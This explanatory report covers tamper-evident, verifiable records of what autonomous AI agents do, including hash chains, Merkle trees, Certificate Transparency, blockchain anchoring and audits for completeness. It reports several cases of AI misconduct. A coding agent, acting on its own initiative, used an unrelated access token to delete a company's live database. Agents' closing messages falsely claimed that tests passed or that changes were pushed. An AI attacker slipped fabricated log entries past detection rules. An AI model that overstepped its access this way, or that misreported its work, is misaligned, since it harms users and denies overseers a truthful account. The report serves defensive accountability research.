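# Publicly verifiable performance histories for autonomous AI agents

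## What is a publicly verifiable performance history, and who would use one?

A publicly verifiable performance history is a record of what an autonomous AI agent did and how it turned out, which outsiders can check without trusting whoever runs the agent. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions with effects outside itself, such as sending payments, changing files or driving a car. Supporters hope these records could help strangers decide whether to hire, lend to or insure an agent, and help establish who is responsible when an agent causes damage.

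An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, shows what people want to know when an agent fails. On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent hit a mismatch in login credentials and, without being told to, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command, which deleted the live database in nine seconds and, as far as Crane could see, its backups too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars.

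Railway gave its account a few days later. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the host had recovered all the data, that it keeps off-site disaster backups, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduced a post of 27 April in which Crane confirmed the recovery. Some public accounts omit the recovery. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page mentions it, but the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is machine-written, lists "significant data loss" and leaves it out, as does Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

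The agent's widely quoted "confession", a list of the safety rules it had broken, is weaker evidence than it looks. The model wrote the list afterwards, at Crane's request, and there is no evidence that it reflects what the software was computing when it sent the command.

Engineers at another firm choosing a coding agent that week would have wanted to know in what fraction of its tasks this agent had run a destructive command that nobody asked for. Crane's post lists earlier failures of Cursor, but they couldn't calculate that rate without the total number of tasks. They would also have wanted to know what Cursor and Anthropic had changed since the deletion.

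A rental company that had bought booking software may not have known that an agent could access its bookings. After records disappeared, the company needed to know which ones were missing, whether they would be restored, and which of four companies was to blame.

An insurer would have asked beforehand how often such losses happen and how much access the agent had. Afterwards, it would have asked whether the policy covered a loss in which the agent used valid credentials and there was no intruder. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers have little claims history for such losses and find them hard to price.

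### What the term covers

The operator of an agent is the person or organisation that runs it and can change or replace it. Here the operator was PocketOS, although Cursor and Anthropic could each alter parts of what PocketOS was running. The operator matters because an agent cannot be liable. The actuary Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, and that the law treats their acts as their owners' acts.

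A trace is the step-by-step log of one piece of an agent's work: the task, the failed login, the search for a token, the delete command, and the server's reply. A performance history records an agent's actions and their outcomes over time. It has to include the many tasks on which nothing went wrong, as well as information that usually arrives after a trace has ended, because an action's consequences can take days to appear.

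A benchmark score resembles a performance history, but it reports how an agent did on tasks that an examiner chose. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a warning in draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark that comes close to a performance history, because agents forecast real events round after round and their scores build up in public.

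A certificate is a named body's statement that a system met certain criteria on a certain date. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes that governments license organisations to verify AI risk controls in this way. A certificate may be based on a performance history, but it reduces that history to a pass or fail and cannot cover what the agent does after the certificate is issued.

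Customer ratings are one of the sources of trust in Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for public agent registries. Ratings record opinions, which can change quickly. For example, Crane was "appalled by Railway's response" on a Saturday, but by Monday, after the data was restored, said they had "always LOVED the service stack and tooling".

A private log may contain every trace a history would need, but the operator controls it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the usual commercial monitoring platforms "assume a cooperative operator". That assumption fails in the disputes where an outsider would want the log.

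### What an entry has to answer

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, says an organisation must be able to reconstruct what happened and when, which agent or human took part, which policy applied, and whether anyone modified the record afterwards. Under the stricter definition in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), every action of a chosen kind must have an entry that binds together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs at the time, and the action's place in the sequence, so that nobody, including the operator, can later deny or alter any of them without a checker noticing. A performance history must also record the outcome. A reader of an entry therefore needs to know which agent acted, what it did, what resulted, who reported it, and whether anything is missing.

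Identifying the agent can also be difficult. Railway's server received a valid token and treated the request like one from a person or a script. The token identified an account, but not who or what was using it.

A performance history needs to record the details of each action. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for agents requires logs to include the action requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. If an entry read "deleted a volume" without identifying it, the PocketOS disaster would look the same as routine cleanup.

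An outcome can change after it is recorded. An honest entry on 25 April would have reported a loss of three months' data, and one written on 27 April would have reported a full recovery. Each outcome therefore needs a date, and the record must allow corrections without erasing earlier versions.

Zhao uses an invented case to show why it matters who writes each record. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address, and the mail gateway logs the delivery. The agent's log holds a confirmation that a user gave in the chat window. Anyone who read only that log would believe the firm's claim, but the firm's authorization server, which issues the permissions that the firm's policy requires, has none on file for that email.

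Under Zhao's rule for judging such claims, one authenticated violation is enough to contradict a claim about all the emails, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records captured every email and that each one complied. Without either, the claim is undecidable. An operator who wants to show that an agent always complied therefore needs much more evidence than a critic who wants to prove a single failure.

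### The technical tools

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short, fixed-length string called a hash, which serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a different one, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find two files that share a hash. In Foresight Arena, an agent combines its forecasts with a random secret and publishes the hash of the result. After the deadline it reveals the forecasts and the secret, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the forecasts haven't changed. A forecast on a single question can take only 10,001 values, so without the secret a rival could hash them all and find the match. An outsider can also use hashes to detect later edits to a log, provided that someone other than the log's keeper holds the hashes.

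To sign a message digitally, the signer uses a key that they keep private. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the message has not changed since it was signed. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design in which each organisation signs its own log of agents' actions, so that it cannot later disown an entry unless someone stole its signing key. The signature shows who vouched for an entry, but an operator can still sign a false one.

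A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies and extend under common rules. Each new block of entries contains the hash of the block before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link, and comparison with the other copies reveals the change. Anyone can read and add entries on a permissionless blockchain. A permissioned blockchain restricts who may write and sometimes who may read. Both kinds preserve whatever their users enter, including false entries. Brömme, who favours putting fingerprints of agents' records on a blockchain, says that this does not "prove semantic truth".

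For *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built software that records every agent action on a user's own computer. The agent cannot tamper with the log, but the computer's owner can stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the log. Zhang suggests running the recorder inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it ran, and storing fingerprints of the log elsewhere. With these changes, which the software does not yet include, a reader would trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the computer's owner.

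A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. *AI needs crypto*, from the venture investor a16z crypto, gives the example of a customer who proves to a bar that they are old enough to drink without showing the address on their licence. An operator could similarly prove that no payment in an agent's ledger exceeded a limit, without revealing the payees. The proof would still be valid if the operator had left a payment out of the ledger, because it covers only the payments recorded there.

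### Whether the record has to be public

Only the operator can read a private record. A shared record is also open to particular outsiders, such as an auditor, an insurer or a trading partner, and a public record is open to everyone. Whether readers can verify a record is a separate question. The OECD's entry on PocketOS is public, but readers can't verify it from the page. The signed logs in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* can be verified, but they stay inside each organisation. Brömme's design publishes the records' fingerprints and keeps their contents private.

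Advocates of public records start with the problem of trust between strangers. a16z crypto's *The missing infrastructure for AI agents* argues that merchants block agents from their websites because an agent has no standard way to prove whom it represents or what it may do. With a public ledger, an agent could carry its identity and past dealings from one platform to another, much as a person carries a credit history. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov add that a good track record is worth money, so whoever controls the ledger has a reason to suppress bad results. Tricia Wang of the Advanced AI Society, interviewed by Roberts (2026) in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, complains that people must currently trust either the AI companies or an outside evaluator such as METR. She wants distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs to replace that trust.

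Several of these advocates have a stake in the answer, most obviously a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies. Its own figures are also a reason for some caution about how much openness helps. After removing sham trading, it estimates that agents pay about $1.6 million a month through x402, a payment system built for them. The press had reported $24 million.

Sceptics can reply that most of these uses need a reliable record but not a public one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "authorised parties" to be able to verify an agent's actions, and does not mention the public. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to the first high-risk systems from December 2027, requires those systems to be able to log events automatically but does not require the logs to be published. Making records reliable may also add little delay. Nian,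 Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditable Agents* that checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

A reliable record does not necessarily need a blockchain. *A Primer for Blockchain* (2019) cites a test by the computer scientists Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais, which says that an ordinary database is better if a record has only one writer. An operator's log of its own agent usually has one writer. An auditor who holds a fingerprint of the log can tell if the operator later edits it.

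Publication also has drawbacks. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) advises designers to ask whether everyone needs the data and whether making it public does any harm. Even Crane, who wanted the public to see the destructive command, blanked out the access token before posting it.

The reply works well for two of the three parties in the PocketOS case. An insurer can demand the logs as a condition of cover, and an injured rental firm can request them from PocketOS under its contract or seek them through a court. The reply works less well for the buyer, who wants evidence from the logs of other firms that use the same agent. Those firms have no obligation to share them with the buyer. A trusted body could collect the logs in confidence and publish only the failure rates, without disclosing any traces. Wang's objection would apply here in full, since the buyer would have to trust the body's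 figures without being able to check them.

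## How can a record be kept so that later changes show?

No cryptography can stop an operator from altering a log on its own computers. A log is tamper-evident if outsiders can detect the alteration.

The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, as in a blockchain. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes Brian Kuan's halo-record, a small open-source package that keeps an agent's log this way. Suppose a log has eight entries and the fifth is a delete command like the one at PocketOS. If someone rewrites the command as a harmless one, the hash of entry 5 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 6. If someone deletes entry 5, entry 6 still contains the missing entry's hash. Swapping entries 4 and 5 breaks the links on both sides of the pair.

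A chain alone is still weak. Entry 8 is the last, so changing it breaks no link. A careful forger can also edit entry 5 and recompute the hashes in entries 6, 7 and 8, leaving no broken links. Kuan advertises *halo-record* as an audit trail "the vendor runs but cannot edit", but customers can rely on that only if they already hold a hash from an earlier copy. The documentation for *bellbook 0.2.0*, a similar library, includes a more accurate warning that detecting the complete replacement of a log "requires an external anchor".

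Anchoring means publishing a hash of the log where the operator cannot change it. The newest hash in a chain, usually 32 bytes long, depends on every earlier entry, so publishing it commits the operator to the whole log. The operator can still leave things out of the log, and Kuan acknowledged in a launch post, *Show HN*, that a chain cannot reveal an omitted entry.

### From a chain to a tree

A reader who knows only the final hash of a chain and wants to confirm that entry 5 belongs to it also needs every later entry. Zhang notes that this work grows in proportion to the length of the log. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the check much shorter.

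The keeper hashes each of the eight events, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. Below, h5 is the hash of event 5, and h56 is the hash of h5 followed by h6.

```
                  root
            /              \
        h1234              h5678
       /     \            /     \
     h12     h34        h56     h78
    /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
   h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
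```

The keeper publishes the root. Later, to prove that event 5 was in the log, it hands a reader the event and three hashes: h6, h78 and h1234. This is an inclusion proof, and the reader checks it in four steps:

1. Hash event 5 to get h5.
2. Hash h5 with h6 to get h56.
3. Hash h56 with h78 to get h5678.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the published root.

To pass off a false event 5, the keeper would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along this path, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. Doubling the number of events adds only one hash to the proof. In Zhang's software, proving that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000 takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes.

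Editing event 5 changes h5, h56, h5678 and the root. Deleting event 5 moves events 6, 7 and 8 and changes the whole right-hand side of the tree. Swapping events 5 and 6 also changes the root, because h6 followed by h5 has a different hash from h5 followed by h6. The keeper can recompute the tree after any of these changes, but the new root will not match the one it published.

An honest log also gets a new root whenever it grows. A reader who saved the root when the log had six events needs to know that the eight-event log still contains those six, unchanged and in order. The keeper can show this with a consistency proof, which here consists of h1234, h56 and h78. The reader hashes h1234 with h56 and should get the old root. Then the reader hashes h56 with h78, hashes h1234 with the result, and should get the new root. If the keeper altered event 5 after the reader saved the old root, no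 value of h56 will produce both roots.

### Different histories for different readers

These proofs do not detect one kind of fraud, in which an operator shows different logs to different people. Cryptographers call this equivocation, or forking the log. For example, an operator could keep two logs that agree up to event 4, but event 5 is the delete command in one and a harmless read in the other. The operator gives an insurer the root of one log and a rental firm the root of the other. Each log passes every check because it is consistent with itself.

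The insurer and the rental firm would discover the fraud if they compared the roots they received for the same number of events. If the operator signed both roots, together they prove misconduct. But readers who don't know of each other are unlikely to compare roots.

Independent witnesses can compare roots on readers' behalf. A witness signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root it signed, so a witness that has signed a root containing one version of event 5 will refuse to sign a root that contains the other. Suppose there are seven witnesses and readers accept only roots that at least four have signed. Any two accepted roots then share at least one signer, so the operator cannot fork the log unless a witness breaks the rule.

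With a shared ledger, by contrast, all readers look up the root in the same public list, so a second root for the same events would appear next to the original.

### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already depend on a system of this kind. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has signed a certificate linking the site's name to its cryptographic key. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for domains including Google's, and the domains' owners had no public list in which to spot them. Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, which they specified in 2013 in RFC 6962. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) later set out a second version. Certificate Transparency is meant to let anyone notice suspect certificates and audit the certificate logs.

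An authority submits a certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate in its Merkle tree. The browser checks the timestamps, while site owners and monitoring services check the logs for certificates that nobody requested. According to the IETF draft *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and a log's failure to produce one is evidence against the log.

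The second version never replaced the original in practice. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, would stop writing to its original-design logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026. A newer design, Static CT, replaced them. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* explains that Filippo Valsorda designed it with help from Let's Encrypt and others, and that caching and compression make it cheaper to serve to many readers. The first such log costs about $10,000 a year to run. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only static logs as current. Chrome's team was also ready to stop requiring the original design in late 2025, when DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the rule that at least one of a certificate's logs must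 use it.

Certificate Transparency is strong evidence that Merkle trees can work at scale between parties who don't trust each other. Browsers can reject a certificate that no log has recorded, which gives certificate authorities a reason to submit all of them, but operators of agents face no similar check. The logs are also not permanent archives. In May 2026, DigiCert gave about a week's notice that it would switch off a group of old logs (Roos, 2026), and Valsorda asked for copies of those that an outside archive had not yet captured. Few people will need those logs because certificates expire, but a lawsuit over something an agent did could begin years later.

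### The Agent Flight Recorder

Laurent Bindschaedler, Quentin Botha and Christoph Siebenbrunner applied the same tools to agents in September 2026. Their *Agent Flight Recorder* is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python that sits between an agent and its tools and records each action as an event with eight fields:

- **Intent:** the tool and arguments that the model proposed.
- **Policy evaluation:** which guardrails checked the proposal, under which version of the policy, and their verdicts.
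- **Human approval:** who approved the action, when, and what prompt they saw.
- **Execution:** the exact command that ran.
- **Effects:** what changed, or what the outside system returned.
- **Context provenance:** the documents and earlier outputs behind the action, and whether it ran in a test or a live environment.
- **Code provenance:** hashes of the agent's software and tools.
- **Delegation provenance:** which other agent, if any, asked for the action and with what authority.

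In the PocketOS case, a trustworthy record of this kind would have shown a delete command against a live system and an empty approval field. It would not have included anything like the agent's "confession". The designers left out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between providers and versions and partly because contracts may forbid logging it.

The recorder writes each event in a strict binary format before hashing it. In ordinary JSON, a common text format for data, two programs can format the same number differently or put the same fields in a different order, and that harmless difference would change the hash and look like tampering. The recorder keeps the full content of each event encrypted and separate from a short record that includes the content's hash. The chain and the tree cover only the short records. This design lets an operator disclose some events without the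 rest.

Events go into batches, or epochs, of 100 in the main tests. Each epoch has its own Merkle root, M, which the recorder combines with the result for the previous epoch:

R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means that one value follows the other. On a blockchain, the recorder publishes only R<sub>t</sub> and a pointer to the previous epoch. If someone removes a whole epoch, the pointer in the next one no longer matches any epoch in the record.

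The threat is an intruder who takes control of the agent's computer at some moment and then tries to edit, delete, reorder or fork the log. The guarantees hold only if at least one of three assumptions is true: the published roots remain available and unchanged, the keys and outside watchers that verifiers rely on remain secure, or someone has a copy of the raw log on another machine.

The system needs little time or storage per event. On synthetic workloads of 10,000 events, the complete version took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. A plain JSON log took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, not the full 48 microseconds that its designers describe as added time. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close an epoch and sign a blockchain transaction, which a live system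 could do in the background. Replaying 38 events from real coding agents gave a smaller overhead of about 14 microseconds.

Anchoring 100,000 events, with one anchor every 100 events, would cost $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a cheaper system that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The designers calculated this by measuring the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network and multiplying it by assumed layer-2 prices. The same anchors would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself. More frequent anchoring costs more but leaves less of the log exposed. Anchoring every 10 events would raise the layer-2 cost to about $23, while anchoring every 1,000 would lower it to 23 cents. At that longer interval, an agent that takes one action a second would go about 17 minutes between anchors.

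To test detection, the designers tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected every reordering and 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those that affected the final event. Adding Merkle trees raised detection of edits and deletions to 100%. Forks went undetected until the designers added anchoring, which exposed all ten. There were no false alarms.

These perfect scores mainly confirm that the code works, because detection follows from the mathematics of hashing. The missed final event implies that the simulated intruder never recomputed the later hashes, since doing so would have hidden a change at any position. Against an intruder who does recompute them, nearly all the protection comes from the hashes that someone else holds.

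The recorder also made logs easier to search. When its designers looked for one guardrail decision in a simulated attack, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured fields returned only the correct one. That benefit comes from having named fields and doesn't require cryptography. The designers also wrote the queries themselves and compared their system with a very basic log.

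### When is a blockchain worth having?

An operator can commit to a log in several ways. It can sign the log's hashes and send them to its partners. It can send each hash to a timestamping authority, which signs it together with the time. It can submit the hashes to a transparency log that someone else runs, or put them on a public blockchain.

| Method | What a reader has to trust | What the parties must settle first | What happens if the operator forks the log |
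|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log | The signing key | Whose key counts | Readers notice only if they compare copies |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | Which authority to accept | The authority can stamp both versions |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or its witnesses | Which log to accept | Both versions appear in the log, if readers know where to look |
| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running and nobody rewrites it | Which chain, contract and account to read | Both versions appear on the chain, if they come from the same account |

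Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is justified when the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral keeper. They think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for a company's internal audits. A timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for partners who already share an auditor.

Their experiments do not test this argument. They report that only the blockchain version let a neutral outsider settle a dispute between two organisations, but it was also the only version with any outside anchor. They did not build a version that used timestamps or a transparency log instead.

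Using a blockchain also requires more agreement than "no pre-agreement" suggests. A reader has to learn which contract and account belong to the recorder, and under the proposed design the operator publishes these in a signed document. The operator could give two readers different documents, each leading to a different but internally consistent history. The parties also need to agree on how to store and disclose the events themselves, because if the only copy is lost, the anchor proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

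Certificate Transparency also shows that strangers can share a neutral record keeper without negotiating over one. Browser makers choose which logs to trust, so a website and its visitors never have to discuss it. An insurer or a marketplace for agents could likewise choose logs for its customers.

Without such a gatekeeper, an operator could send its hashes to several timestamping authorities, in the hope that a future opponent would accept at least one of them. That would prove that a version of the log existed at a certain time, but not that it was the only version. A blockchain works better for this if readers know the operator's account, because anyone can see everything the account has published. In the Flight Recorder's design, if there are two roots for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

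A blockchain therefore has a real advantage only for readers who have no agreed keeper or gatekeeper in common and who can reliably identify the operator's account. PocketOS's insurer and customers could instead name a timestamping authority in their contracts. A buyer comparing coding agents has no such contract and is the most likely to benefit from a public ledger.

### After an intruder takes control

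Suppose an intruder takes over an agent's computer at noon, and the recorder last published a root at 11:59. The intruder cannot change anything from before 11:59 without detection, but can rewrite entries from the final minute because no outsider holds a hash of them. After noon the intruder decides what the recorder writes, and false entries will pass every later check. The Flight Recorder takes this boundary from work that the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published in 1999.

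Frequent anchoring shortens the exposed period but cannot remove it. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps running and the exposed period grows. An operator could also delay an anchor on purpose, and outsiders will notice only if someone is watching the schedule.

The boundary is more troubling when the operator is the suspect, because the operator has controlled the computer since the first entry. Even so, anchoring stops the operator from waiting for all the other evidence and then writing a log to fit it. An operator that published a root every minute would have had about a minute after a database was deleted to invent a false account, before it knew what its host's logs or its customers' complaints would reveal.

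### When the cryptography ages

The outcome of a dispute in fifteen years may depend on a hash that an operator publishes today, but cryptographic methods weaken as researchers find better attacks. AI models have begun to find some of these attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview in July 2026 to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither result affected a system in use. Outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack because, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out, anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys.

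Outsiders have much less information about the latest findings. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

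Anthropic and OpenAI did not name an algorithm or say whether the weaknesses they reported concern signatures, encryption or hash functions. They also did not say how much an attack would cost, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Bitcoin's transaction signatures depend on elliptic curves, and that the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect these.

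The damage to an archive depends on which kind of method is affected. If a signature scheme fails, a forger can sign new entries in an operator's name and backdate them. Old anchors still expose the forgery, because a backdated entry will not fit under any root from before the break. New anchors are less safe. The Flight Recorder signs its blockchain transactions with an elliptic-curve scheme, so an attacker who broke that scheme could publish a false root for a future epoch before the real recorder did. The false root would then count because it was published first.

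If the hash function fails, the tree itself is at risk. The easier attack is to create two inputs with the same hash. A dishonest operator could then prepare two versions of a new event, log one, and show the other later. Altering an old event is harder, because the forger must match an existing hash. The companies' statement offers some indirect reassurance. One of the NIST standards they describe as unaffected, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures from hash functions and can use SHA-256, as the Flight Recorder does. But SLH-DSA was designed to stay secure even if someone can create two inputs with the same hash, so its security would not rule out the easier attack.

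Archivists can renew a record before its cryptography fails. They hash all the original entries again with a newer function, include the old roots and signatures in the new tree, and publish the new root. A later reader can then see that the old evidence existed while the old methods were still sound. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, similarly concludes from the US National Security Agency's advisory of 2 December that being ready means being able to change algorithms rather than trusting any one of them.

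Renewing the hashes requires the original entries, because hashing only the old hashes would carry their weakness forward. Rehashing the entries takes little computing. In the Flight Recorder's format, a log of 100,000 events is about 51 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hash in about a second.

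## How can outsiders know that nothing was left out or made up?

Hashes and signatures can reveal later changes to a log, but not omitted actions or false entries. If the agent at PocketOS had sent its delete command without logging it, every root the operator had published would still have matched the log.

Zhao notes that financial auditors test separately for occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. To test occurrence, an auditor picks an entry in the books and looks for outside evidence of it. To test completeness, the auditor starts from outside evidence, such as a customer's confirmation, and looks for the matching entry. Both tests need evidence that the bookkeeper did not write, and by default there is no such evidence to check an agent's log against.

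Zhao also proves that cryptography cannot make up for a lack of independent records. Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that an agent never deleted a live database without approval. The operator writes the log and may leave actions out, and an unapproved deletion could happen without changing any record outside the operator's control. Then signatures, hash chains and independently held checkpoints of the operator's entries can never justify concluding that no such deletion happened.

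The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent never broke the rule. The second is the same except for one unapproved deletion, which the operator left out of the log. The signed entries, the checkpoints and the outside records are identical in both, so an auditor who sees only these must reach the same verdict for each. The auditor can therefore never safely confirm the claim that the agent never broke the rule, because it is false in the second history.

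In practice, the proof's usefulness depends on whether an action can happen without leaving a mark in somebody else's records. The proof also covers only omissions, because Zhao's model assumes that operators never invent actions. An experiment that Zhao cites tested both omissions and invented actions.

### The 28 falsified logs

The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then made aider falsify entries. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, such as a report that the tests pass.

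All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check because the harness computed the hashes over the false text. A separate process outside the harness's control kept its own ledger of the messages to and from the model, the programs started and the files changed. The researchers compared each log with the ledger in both directions, which exposed all 28. Anything in the ledger but not in the log was an omission, and anything in the log without a match in the ledger was an invention.

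That was an easy test, since the researchers knew what was false. They then ran agents on another company's model and finalized the comparison rules before the runs began. The comparison caught 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 intact ones. An AI attacker that knew the rules got 35 fabrications past them by reusing genuine sentences from the log. A one-line change to the rules stopped this but also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 intact logs in one format.

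Carefully reading a log is a less reliable way to detect changes than comparing it with a second account. Panels of three people spotted 37% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the intact ones.

Logs also have gaps when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a reply contains more than one, SWE-agent rejects it and records neither the reply nor the rejection. These rejections left gaps in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs on the third company's model. The rejected calls never ran, so no action is missing from the logs, but a reader would be misled about what the model had attempted. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them.

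With an outside ledger, outsiders must instead trust whoever keeps it. For one set of runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and these matched the ledger exactly. An outsider could repeat that check only with help from the provider or access to the operator's account.

### What agents report about their own work

People who use coding agents often read only the agent's closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the harness's logs in 5,115 sessions by real developers. On average, the messages left out 90.6% of the actions the agents had executed. A language model that saw only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

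Brevity explains much of this. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. The study matched each claim to at most one action, so even an honest message with four claims would have left out at least about 93% of 59 actions. The average therefore shows that a summary cannot replace a log, but not that agents hide things. Omission was also only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

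The claims about results are more worrying. They made up about a third of all claims, and some had no basis in the log. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no push command. The study gives no reliable rate for these false claims, because the AI model that judged them often accepted claims that a human reviewer rejected. It also covers only coding agents and treats the harness's log as accurate.

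### Remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to send every action of a certain kind through a gateway, as a firm does when it routes all its email through one server. If the agent's team does not control the gateway, an auditor can compare the gateway's log with the team's. This assumes that the agent has no other way to take those actions. A gateway that covered only the credentials PocketOS meant its agent to use would have missed the deletion, because the agent used a different token.

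An operator can block the routes that bypass logging. Dai and colleagues confined their later runs to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. It is harder to confine an agent that needs a browser, a command line and a company's passwords to do its job.

Numbering the events on each channel makes some omissions visible. If a log holds entries 41, 42 and 44, a reader knows that entry 43 is missing. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose, but have not built, a system that places recorders outside the agents' reach at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of work. Each recorder numbers and hashes its entries and publishes the hashes.

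Numbering the entries in a record doesn't help detect actions taken through unrecorded channels, and it exposes the loss of the newest entry only when another arrives. Sardianos and colleagues therefore propose that the operator publish, before the agent starts work, a signed list of the channels it records and those it knows it does not. An investigator could then tell whether evidence had disappeared or had never existed. A dishonest recorder could still omit an event without leaving a gap in the numbering, so the researchers want matching evidence from recorders in separate organisations before anyone assigns blame.

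Designers can also require a system to store evidence of an action before the action may run. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes such a system and claims that its audit trail is therefore complete. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests whether a similar rule still holds during breakdowns. Shaw's system, Oathpost, decides whether an agent's tool call may go ahead. It stores each decision before announcing it, and gives no answer if it cannot store the decision.

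Shaw crashed, froze, slowed and disconnected parts of the system in 70 test runs with 155,946 requests. The log contained every decision the agent's side received. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk. With this setting, crashes lost seven decisions in five runs, but every hash chain still passed verification.

A stored permission does not prove the action took place. In 287 cases Oathpost recorded a decision but the agent's side never received an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the deadline. The rule also slows decisions. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's agents could get about 58 decisions a second before delays grew too long.

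The guarantee holds only if the operator is honest and actions cannot bypass Oathpost. It also depends on how the operator has set Oathpost to handle outages, which an outsider would need to know. By default, Oathpost lets actions proceed during an outage and records that they ran without a decision.

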